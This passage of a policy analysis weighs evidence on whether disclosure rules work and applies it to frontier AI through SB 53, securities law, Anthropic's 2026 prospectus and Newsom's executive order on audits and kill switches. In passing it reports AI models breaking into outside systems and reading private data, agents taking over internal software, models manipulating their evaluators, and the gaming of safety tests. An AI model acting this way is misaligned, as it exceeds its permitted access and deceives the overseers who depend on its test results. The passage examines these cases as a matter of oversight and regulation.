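Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California and found that admissions for foodborne illness fell by 0.19 in logarithms (about 17%) in both places. Admissions for other digestive illnesses rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect of grading is therefore about zero (0.02 from the unrounded figures). The original equation gives −0.28 on the same data because it fits a single trend to both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles.

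Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in an article with the same title, that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule may have improved restaurants there too. That is possible, but the comparison would look the same whether the rule improved restaurants equally in both places or had no effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so grading may still have changed how restaurants and diners behaved.

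### Better figures without better safety

A company under pressure to report good figures can either reduce the danger or change what it counts. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, by hospital or by surgeon. Suppose a surgeon treats 90 ordinary patients, each with a 1% chance of dying, and 10 severely ill patients, each with a 20% chance. The expected death rate is 2.9%. If the surgeon declines the 10 severe cases, the expected rate falls to 1%, even though the surgery has not improved. The states adjust the published rates for how ill the patients are, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses.

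Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using national records of elderly patients. They compared everyone at risk of needing heart surgery in the two states with similar patients in other states. They included people who never had an operation, since a study of surgical patients alone would have missed those whom surgeons turned away. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the paper, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

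The report cards also helped match patients with more suitable hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the cards raised spending and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients. The finding covers only the early years, and hospitals may have behaved better once the adjustment for risk improved.

Yang and colleagues found that some companies moved emissions from power plants that had to report to smaller plants that did not. A frontier developer could likewise avoid disclosure without necessarily becoming safer, either by training a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations or by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use and publishing nothing about it.

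Companies can also report wrong figures. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared emissions reported in the TRI with readings from EPA air monitors. Measured pollution did not always fall when companies reported large reductions. They also checked whether the first digits of the reported numbers followed Benford's law, a pattern common in natural data, where about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Reports on two tightly regulated substances, lead and nitric acid, did not fit the pattern, which suggests that companies estimated or invented some figures.

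An air monitor also records pollution from traffic and other factories, so a mismatch at one site doesn't prove that a particular plant lied. Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica once prepared to investigate what looked like flagrant pollution in the inventory and found that none of it was real.

Inspectors can distort a measure too. In Los Angeles, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which also notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found inconsistent scoring in New York's restaurant inspections. An auditor that wants to keep an AI developer as a client may also be tempted to be lenient.

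### What incident reports achieved

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake after misreading similar instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year, but pilots hesitated to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

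Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send the Aviation Safety Reporting System roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions before removing names. They then warn the FAA or the industry of urgent hazards and publish the anonymized reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

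Nobody has measured how many crashes the system prevented. It began across the whole United States at once, so there is no comparison group, and aircraft, radar and training all improved in the same decades. Reporting is voluntary, so many reports about one runway may show only that its users report diligently. The reports are valuable because they describe specific hazards, such as a confusing chart, that an airline can correct before they cause deaths.

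California's reporting channel lacks the features that made pilots willing to report. Cal OES shares reports with the Attorney General, who can sue, and the law offers no leniency for a company that reports a near miss. Anonymity also protects pilots better because aviation has far more people. If an anonymized AI report described agents attacking a software registry, many readers could guess the company.

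The US reporting rule for automated vehicles is closer to the AI laws because it puts the duty on companies. Since June 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required them to report crashes that meet factual tests, such as whether someone went to hospital, an airbag inflated or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, so they don't have to decide whether a crash raised the risk of a worse one. Companies originally had to report serious crashes within a day and send an update after ten days. NHTSA extended the reporting deadline to five days in 2025.

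On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the company had video of it.

California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had withheld that part of the video. Cruise insisted it had shown officials everything. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired found that employees had played the video in meetings without pointing out the dragging, and that poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing it.

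Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. Losing its permits hurt the company much more. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cost and competition also influenced that decision, so the false report explains only part of the loss.

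Cruise's omission came to light because there was a victim, emergency workers had freed her, and officials could demand the video. An agent that escapes into a developer's own network may leave no victim outside the company, and its logs may be the only record. California's motor-vehicle department could also take Cruise's cars off the road, while Cal OES can't take a model out of service. The threat of losing a permit gave Cruise a much stronger reason to be accurate than a $1 million fine gives a frontier developer.

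Data breach notification laws are the closest example of an incident-reporting rule whose effect has been measured. They require companies to tell customers when thieves may have taken their personal information. Customers can then protect their accounts, and the company has a reason to prevent another breach. US states adopted these laws in different years, so researchers can compare identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one.

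A 2008 draft by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and found "no statistically significant effect", as quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. The same researchers later used data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

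Even the later estimate is uncertain. A law that makes people more alert to identity theft may also lead to more complaints, which would hide some of its benefit. A company with customers in many states may notify them all, so people in states without a law may benefit too. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the question "far from settled". Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a newer study by Aniket Kesari that separates the laws by whom a company must notify, who can enforce the duty and how likely harm must be before notice is required. These differences matter for AI as well, since a report that reaches only a weak agency may have very different effects from one that reaches potential victims.

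### The studies compared

| Disclosure | Comparison | Result | Who produced the information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records (Christensen and colleagues) | Mines whose owners did not file with the SEC | 11% fewer violations, 13% fewer injuries | Government inspectors | The rule followed a disaster |
| Workplace press releases (Johnson) | Neighbours of violators just below the cutoff | 73% fewer violations nearby | Government inspectors | Covers only fines near the cutoff |
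| Toxic releases (Konar and Cohen) | Other companies in the same industry | Larger cuts where shares fell most | The companies | All covered plants began reporting at once; unreliable figures |
| Greenhouse gases (Yang and colleagues) | Power plants outside the rule | 7% lower emission rates | The companies | Some emissions moved to exempt plants |
| Restaurant grades (Jin and Leslie; Ho and colleagues) | Other parts of California | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful | County inspectors | A salmonella outbreak distorted the comparison |
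| Surgeons' report cards (Dranove and colleagues) | States without report cards | Worse outcomes for sicker patients | Hospitals, with state adjustments | Short run only |
| Breach notices (Romanosky and colleagues) | States that had not yet passed a law | None in 2008; later estimate 6.1% less identity theft | The companies | Relies on victims' complaints |

Disclosure changed behaviour most clearly where people could compare the disclosed measure and act on it, where their reaction hurt the discloser, and where an independent party checked the facts. Frontier AI only partly meets each of these conditions.

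### A comparable measure

Every restaurant in Los Angeles got the same inspection, so diners could compare grades. Frontier developers choose their own tests for dangerous abilities, so their results are harder to compare. One may report how many simulated network attacks its model completed, while another may report how much its model helped novices with a biology task. State law specifies which topics a report must cover but not which tests to use. Even a shared test can give different scores if one company gives its model more time.

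Jin and Leslie's results suggest that the format of disclosure matters a great deal. In some cities, restaurants could choose whether to post the grade, and hygiene improved almost as much as where posting was compulsory. Those restaurants may have expected a mandate soon, so the comparison isn't perfect. But it suggests that a standard test with voluntary publication could reveal more than compulsory reports in which every company measures something different.

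The way information is presented also affects how people respond to it. When San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%. A state could likewise ask AI developers to put a one-page table of common results at the front of their long system cards.

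Companies could also game a standard test. A developer could train its model to refuse the exact questions in a biology test while leaving it able to answer similar ones. An independent body could reduce this risk by keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly, but changing them would make scores harder to compare from year to year.

Even with better tests, the effect of a disclosure law on frontier AI would be hard to measure, because only a few companies train frontier models and serious incidents should be rare. The TRI, by contrast, covers more than 21,000 facilities. Suppose all developers together have an average of two reportable incidents a year, and a new law cuts the true rate to one. If incidents occur independently, about 41% of years would have one or none even without the law, so officials would need many years of data to tell whether it had worked. If they counted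 near misses instead, a fall from 200 to 100 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but it would show an improvement only if companies were still looking as hard as before.

### Users who can act

A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can eat elsewhere, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no dealings with the company. Customers who buy a programming model may not care that it could help someone else build a weapon. People who live near a chemical plant are in a position similar to that of these victims, and they depend on newspapers, investors and governments to act for them.

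Disclosure can work even when customers can't switch suppliers. Since the late 1990s, US water utilities, which households can rarely switch between, have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and found that larger utilities, which had to mail the reports, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Embarrassment or pressure from local politicians may have been enough to bring about the reduction. AI developers serve people across the world, so they have no single community to answer to, but they depend on governments for contracts and permission to build data centres.

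Employees may be the most effective users of disclosed information. Johnson found that press releases improved safety where unions were strong and had no detectable effect where unions were weak. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but their skills are scarce, and they can threaten to leave. Johnson also told the American Economic Association that workers at companies such as Google use social media to publicize bad practices. This pressure works only if employees care more about safety than about pay or beating competitors. Employees also can't use confidential reports to compare their employer with others.

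Specialists can read disclosures and act on them for everyone else. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework closely enough to accuse the company of breaking it, which no ordinary customer was likely to do. The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that a disclosure can cause trouble for a company even if only one expert reads it carefully. Experts need enough detail to find faults, so a detailed document for them serves a different purpose from a short public summary.

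### A cost to the company

The restaurants in these studies had 5% of their revenue at stake, and the mines' owners had 0.41% of their share price at stake. Frontier developers face small fines, and nobody has measured how many customers they lose after a bad safety report. Some customers may read a warning that a model is exceptionally good at hacking as evidence that it is also exceptionally good at programming, in which case a frank report could help sales.

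Disclosure can also penalize the wrong company, since a developer that searches its logs for incidents may look worse than one that doesn't. Hospitals that accepted the sickest patients had a similar problem. Mine safety reporting avoided much of this problem because the law required inspectors to visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. An AI law could set a minimum standard for monitoring, so that a clean record would be better evidence that a developer had few incidents.

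Publicity about one company may still influence others. The employers in Johnson's study improved after reading about another employer's fine. There are so few frontier developers that each hears immediately when another gets into trouble, and Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Johnson's results would predict this reaction, though one example can't show how often it will happen.

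### A check on accuracy

Frontier AI is weakest on independent verification. The companies choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and write the reports, so their disclosures resemble the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) more than the mine-safety records. The EPA could at least compare a factory's report with measurements of the air outside, but outsiders can test a released AI model only with its safeguards on, and they can't test an internal model at all.

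Illinois's audits could fill part of this gap from 2028. An auditor who only reads the company's records could check whether the report matches them, just as Cruise's account could have been checked against its own video. To check the records themselves, the auditor would have to rerun a random sample of tests on the model and compare the scores. De Marchi and Hamilton needed pollution monitors that the factories did not control, and an AI auditor similarly needs access to the model and logs that neither the company nor its agents can edit.

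## Securities law as a route to disclosure of AI risk

A company that sells shares in the United States may not mislead buyers about facts that matter to their decision. This rule covers much that the AI laws leave out, because it applies to companies of any size, including developers below the compute thresholds, and to misleading statements on any subject, not only catastrophes. Investors can also sue, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. But the rule protects people only as investors, so a patient harmed when an AI agent attacks a hospital has no claim under it.

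### What makes a fact material

Companies are liable only for misleading investors about "material" facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a manufacturer that had falsely denied being in merger talks. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed together with its magnitude for the company.

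If a developer sees a 2% chance that a safety failure will cost it 40% of its value, its expected loss is 0.8% of its value (0.02 × 0.40). Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its November offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). For a company of that size, the expected loss would be about $8.8 billion.

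No fixed percentage makes a fact material. Suppose a company faces a 2% chance of an event that would cut its share price by 40%, an expected loss of 0.8%. Mine owners' shares fell by about half that much when they announced an imminent-danger order. The expected loss also doesn't show how bad the outcome could be. A 40% chance of losing 2% has the same expected loss, but many shares lose 2% in an ordinary week, while a 40% fall would be a disaster for most investors. A reasonable investor would probably want to know about the 2% chance of such a fall.

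Even so, a company doesn't have to disclose every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the ban on misleading statements in Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. A private developer that tells investors nothing about its safety tests may therefore be within the law, while one that boasts about the tests and hides a failed one may not be.

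### When outsiders bear the loss

The calculation in *Basic* counts harm to the company, so it can miss most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage to other people. Society's expected loss is $100 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $20 billion. If the victims couldn't prove which model was responsible, and the company lost only $10 billion, the shareholders' expected loss would be $200 million, or 0.02% of the company's value.

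CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at the offer price.

An accident would usually cost a company more than the damages it paid, because customers might leave and governments might intervene, as happened to Cruise. A pension fund with shares across the economy would also lose money through other companies that the accident harmed. These indirect losses are the best reason to expect investors to care about harm to people outside the company.

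The calculation fails completely for human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Multiplied by a total loss, that probability would be one of the most material facts any company has ever had to disclose. But it gives an investor little reason to prefer one investment to another because, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

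### Companies that exaggerated their AI

Regulators have used securities law mainly against AI washing, in which a company misleads investors or customers about its use of AI or what its AI can do. The SEC announced its first two such settlements in March 2024, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions.

| Company | What it claimed | What was true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had not used the data in this way | $225,000 penalty |
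| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The SEC found the claim false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation (January 2025) | Its voice system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help, and the early units ran on another company's technology | Order to stop violating the law, with no fine |
| Nate (April 2025) | Its shopping app used AI to complete purchases without human help | Contractors made the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero | Prosecutors charged the founder with securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison |

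Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data, but kept making the claim in some places until 2023. Both advisers broke rules that protect an adviser's clients. The other two cases concerned people who bought a company's own securities. Presto had been listed on Nasdaq, and Nate was a private start-up that had raised more than $40 million.

Nate's case matters for frontier developers because it shows that an unlisted company can commit securities fraud. OpenAI is still private and was seeking money from investors in October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If it told those investors that its test environments were secure, knowing they weren't, they could sue. The public would probably not hear of the statement, since a private company can pitch to investors confidentially.

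### Would the same rules catch overstated safety?

The anti-fraud rules also apply to companies that hide a danger, which none of these four did. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its 737 MAX airliner. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified a safety problem in the flight-control software.

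A false statement doesn't have to appear in a financial document to support a securities fraud claim. In 2024, a federal judge let the SEC pursue the software company SolarWinds over a web page that allegedly overstated its password and access controls. He dismissed most of the other claims, and the SEC dropped the case in 2025. A false sentence in a published safety framework or system card could support a similar claim.

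Such a claim would be harder to prove than AI washing. Payroll records can show that people were doing the work a company attributed to AI, but "this model poses very low risk" is a judgement. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about share offerings, an opinion can still mislead if the company doesn't hold it, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect. A developer that told investors it believed a model was safe, without mentioning that its safety team had objected, might be liable.

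Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused them to lose money. SB 53's ban on false statements requires no financial loss. The SEC acted against Boeing after hundreds of people had died, so securities law may punish an overstatement only after the harm has occurred.

### What a public offering adds

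A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC. It includes a prospectus that must describe the material "risk factors" that make the investment speculative or risky. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable to buyers for a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement, even if it made an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have their own reason to check a developer's safety claims.

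A 1995 law gives listed companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts, if they attach meaningful warnings. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an offering prospectus if specific warnings accompany it, but the company has less protection than it will have once it is listed.

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $60 because the prospectus had left out a safety failure, buyers could claim up to $23 a share. If all of them qualified, the claims could total $22.5 billion, far more than any single penalty under SB 53.

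Investors generally can't recover under section 11 while the shares are worth more than the offer price, and Anthropic's closed at about $97 on their first day. Investors must also show that their own shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). The Tech Portal reports that some employees could sell existing shares from the first day, so someone who bought on the open market may be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering.

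### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026, published the document on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so Anthropic's prospectus has no close equivalent from its main rival. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. Its risk factors run to 38 pages and Anthropic's to 93, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The comparison is limited because SpaceX is also a rocket company and page counts are a poor measure of candour.

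The prospectus describes cybersecurity tests in which four Anthropic models gained access to outside computer systems. A partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet during sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. In one case, a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a person's private data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls these failures "previously undisclosed", but they appear to include the three break-ins that Anthropic announced in July, which had a similar cause. The prospectus therefore probably added detail about incidents that were already public.

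Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to better protect the weights from theft. A system card wouldn't normally reveal this, because it describes a model that the company is releasing. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to announce such a delay either, although the announcement could help the public learn how well the company thinks it can protect its most valuable models.

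The prospectus differs most from the system cards in how it treats uncertainty. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties. In the prospectus, it warned investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Models, including Anthropic's own, have tried to manipulate the systems that evaluate them. Anthropic added that its ability to measure alignment "may decline", Nolan reports. It also said that it may not notice a sharp acceleration in AI development until afterwards, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*.

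The two accounts are consistent, since a company can find no problem and still doubt its tests. They reflect different legal pressures. A company can be held liable for leaving bad news out of a prospectus, whereas a system card also helps to launch a product. Readers deciding how much to trust a card's conclusions should therefore also read the prospectus.

The prospectus leaves out information that a safety researcher would want. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, although Anthropic had separately put safety work at about 6% of its research computing in one week of July. The published version warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the reports on it mention no estimate of their probability. Amodei's own estimate of 10% to 25% is more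 informative than that warning. Thezvi complains that the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

A prospectus also describes safety in terms of its effect on shareholders. Anthropic lists pauses in training as a risk to investors because they could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. Shareholders could use the same disclosures to demand fewer pauses, but they would have little power to insist, since the founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders who wanted more caution couldn't outvote the founders either, though they could sell or sue.

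### Cyberattacks after a company lists

Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must decide without unreasonable delay whether a cybersecurity incident is material and, if it is, report it publicly within four business days of that decision. A listed developer that decides on a Thursday that a theft was material must report it by the following Wednesday. The deadline does not apply if the US Attorney General finds that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

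A listed developer would probably have to announce the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody was hurt, because the weights are among its most valuable assets. This requirement would close a gap in the state AI laws, and the announcement would reach everyone at once.

The rule covers less when a developer's model is the attacker, because an incident counts only if it threatens the reporting company's own systems or the data in them. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software service might have qualified if OpenAI had been listed and the takeover had been material. Any duty to report the attack on Hugging Face's servers would have fallen on Hugging Face, if it had been listed. The same would apply to the owners of the outside systems that Anthropic's models entered. A developer could still have to disclose such an attack if leaving it out made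 its other statements misleading.

### Whether anyone uses risk factors

Critics say that risk factors are boilerplate, copied from one filing to the next to protect the company. The SEC shares some of this concern, and since 2020 it has required a summary of no more than two pages when the risk factor section exceeds 15. A long list helps a company in court because buyers can't easily claim they weren't warned, so lawyers have a reason to include every danger but little reason to rank them. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a joke risk factor about products that might "precipitate the collapse of civilization", and Anthropic's real warning a few weeks later was similar.

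The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, and they rose 17% on the first day. Some investors may have weighed the risks and decided that the likely profits were larger, but funds that track a share index buy whatever is in the index, whatever the risks. These funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

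Research on ordinary companies suggests that risk factors are useful to the few who read them. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared each US company's regular reports with its earlier ones, using filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording went on to have lower returns, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative about later returns. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, so most investors had apparently missed the changes. Anyone watching Anthropic could therefore benefit from comparing each new set of risk factors with the last.

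Litigants have used risk factors more directly. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit revived a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. These cases give a developer's lawyers a strong reason to say that a break-in has happened, as Anthropic did, and to update the risk factors when they learn of another.

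## Disclosure as a politically feasible first step

California's legislature turned to disclosure only after Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill would have required safety plans, yearly audits and a way to shut models down. By November 2026, his administration was recommending versions of all three. Those two years offer a test of whether a disclosure law leads to stronger rules or delays them.

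### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (July 2025). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the whole system down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and set standards for auditors. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced by LegiPlex, audits would have started on 1 January 2026, and the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted reports.

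The penalties were also much heavier than SB 53's. If a model injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

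Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the dangers the bill addressed were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports, and some technology executives called them science fiction. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an August 2024 letter that Congress should make such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, and after lawmakers made many of them, its chief executive told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he wasn't certain.

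In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said the bill put strict rules on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks, and that regulation should be based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

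The objection about small models applies at least as much to SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold and exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. The incidents of 2026 don't support the objection, since the best-documented ones involved models from the largest developers. His demand for evidence was more reasonable in 2024, when few people outside the companies had seen a model attack anything without being told to.

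### How SB 53 gained audits and lost them

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues that became the basis for SB 53. A press account reposted on Slashdot, *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*, noted that the report "steers clear" of SB 1047's more divisive provisions, such as the shutdown mechanism.

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 before he added the disclosure duties in July. The Assembly's privacy committee then strengthened the bill by adding yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety policies, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. The committee approved the bill 10–0.

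Neither bill's audit provision became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the legislature removed the provision from SB 53 in early September "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. One change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

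The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and labour groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. OpenAI was mainly concerned about duplication, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

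This history suggests that the legislature would have accepted more than disclosure. Both houses had passed SB 1047 with audits in it, and the committee vote on SB 53's audits was unanimous. The obstacles were industry opposition and Governor Newsom, who had already vetoed SB 1047. Political feasibility in 2025 therefore depended largely on what Newsom was likely to sign.

### The case for starting with disclosure

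A stricter bill protects nobody if the governor vetoes it. If the realistic choice in 2025 was between SB 53 and no law, supporters of stricter rules lost nothing by accepting SB 53, and they gained a statute that later legislatures could amend.

Disclosure also makes sense when a government doesn't know how large the danger is. If catastrophic risk turns out to be small, developers will have spent some staff time on documents, and most large developers were already writing similar ones. If the risk turns out to be large, officials will already have definitions, a reporting channel and some experience reading companies' reports. A mistaken safety standard would do more harm, because it could keep a useful model off the market.

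People who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is can support disclosure without first settling that disagreement. Someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated can expect the published results to show it, while someone who expects a disaster can hope for a warning. A ban on releasing models with "unreasonable" risk doesn't allow the same compromise, because the two would disagree about which models it covered.

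Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and expect it to produce evidence for later laws. They also point out that many governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, so its practical lessons should be useful even to governments that don't copy the statute.

### The case against

SB 53 was in force during the Hugging Face breach, and it neither prevented the attack nor required OpenAI to report it. A disclosure law can look like protection to voters who don't follow the details. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office after the breach about his veto of SB 1047, a spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53, which Newsom had signed "to address the emergence of frontier AI". Newsom had feared that SB 1047 would create a "false sense of security", but a law that sets no safety standard is at least as likely to create one.

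SB 53 also gives an advantage to companies that already publish safety documents, because competitors that published less have more work to do to comply. This is partly the purpose of the law. The risk is that companies comfortable with a light rule will oppose a stricter one.

Critics of the veto object most to the lost time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years". The audit dates fit that estimate, since audits under SB 1047 would have begun in January 2026 and those in Illinois begin in January 2028. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote New York's original bill, compared the veto to waiting for an attack before planning a response. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning instead.

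The two-year estimate assumes that SB 1047 would have worked on schedule. Its first audits might not have been finished by July 2026, and a company could have delayed them by suing. Even so, auditors and a state board would have gained experience during 2026, whereas California will not publish its criteria for verifiers until 2027.

### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom signed the order on 18 September 2026. The text of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on the feasibility and likely effect of four changes to state law:

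- making large frontier developers host independent verifiers on site for regular audits;
- having such organizations verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

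An executive order can't amend a statute, so Newsom could ask for advice on these changes but not make them. He appointed four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Three of them had worked for or advised the federal government on technology.

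The agency met its deadline. UA.News dates the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, to 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. The table compares the report's main recommendations with the earlier bills.

| Measure | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as passed | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
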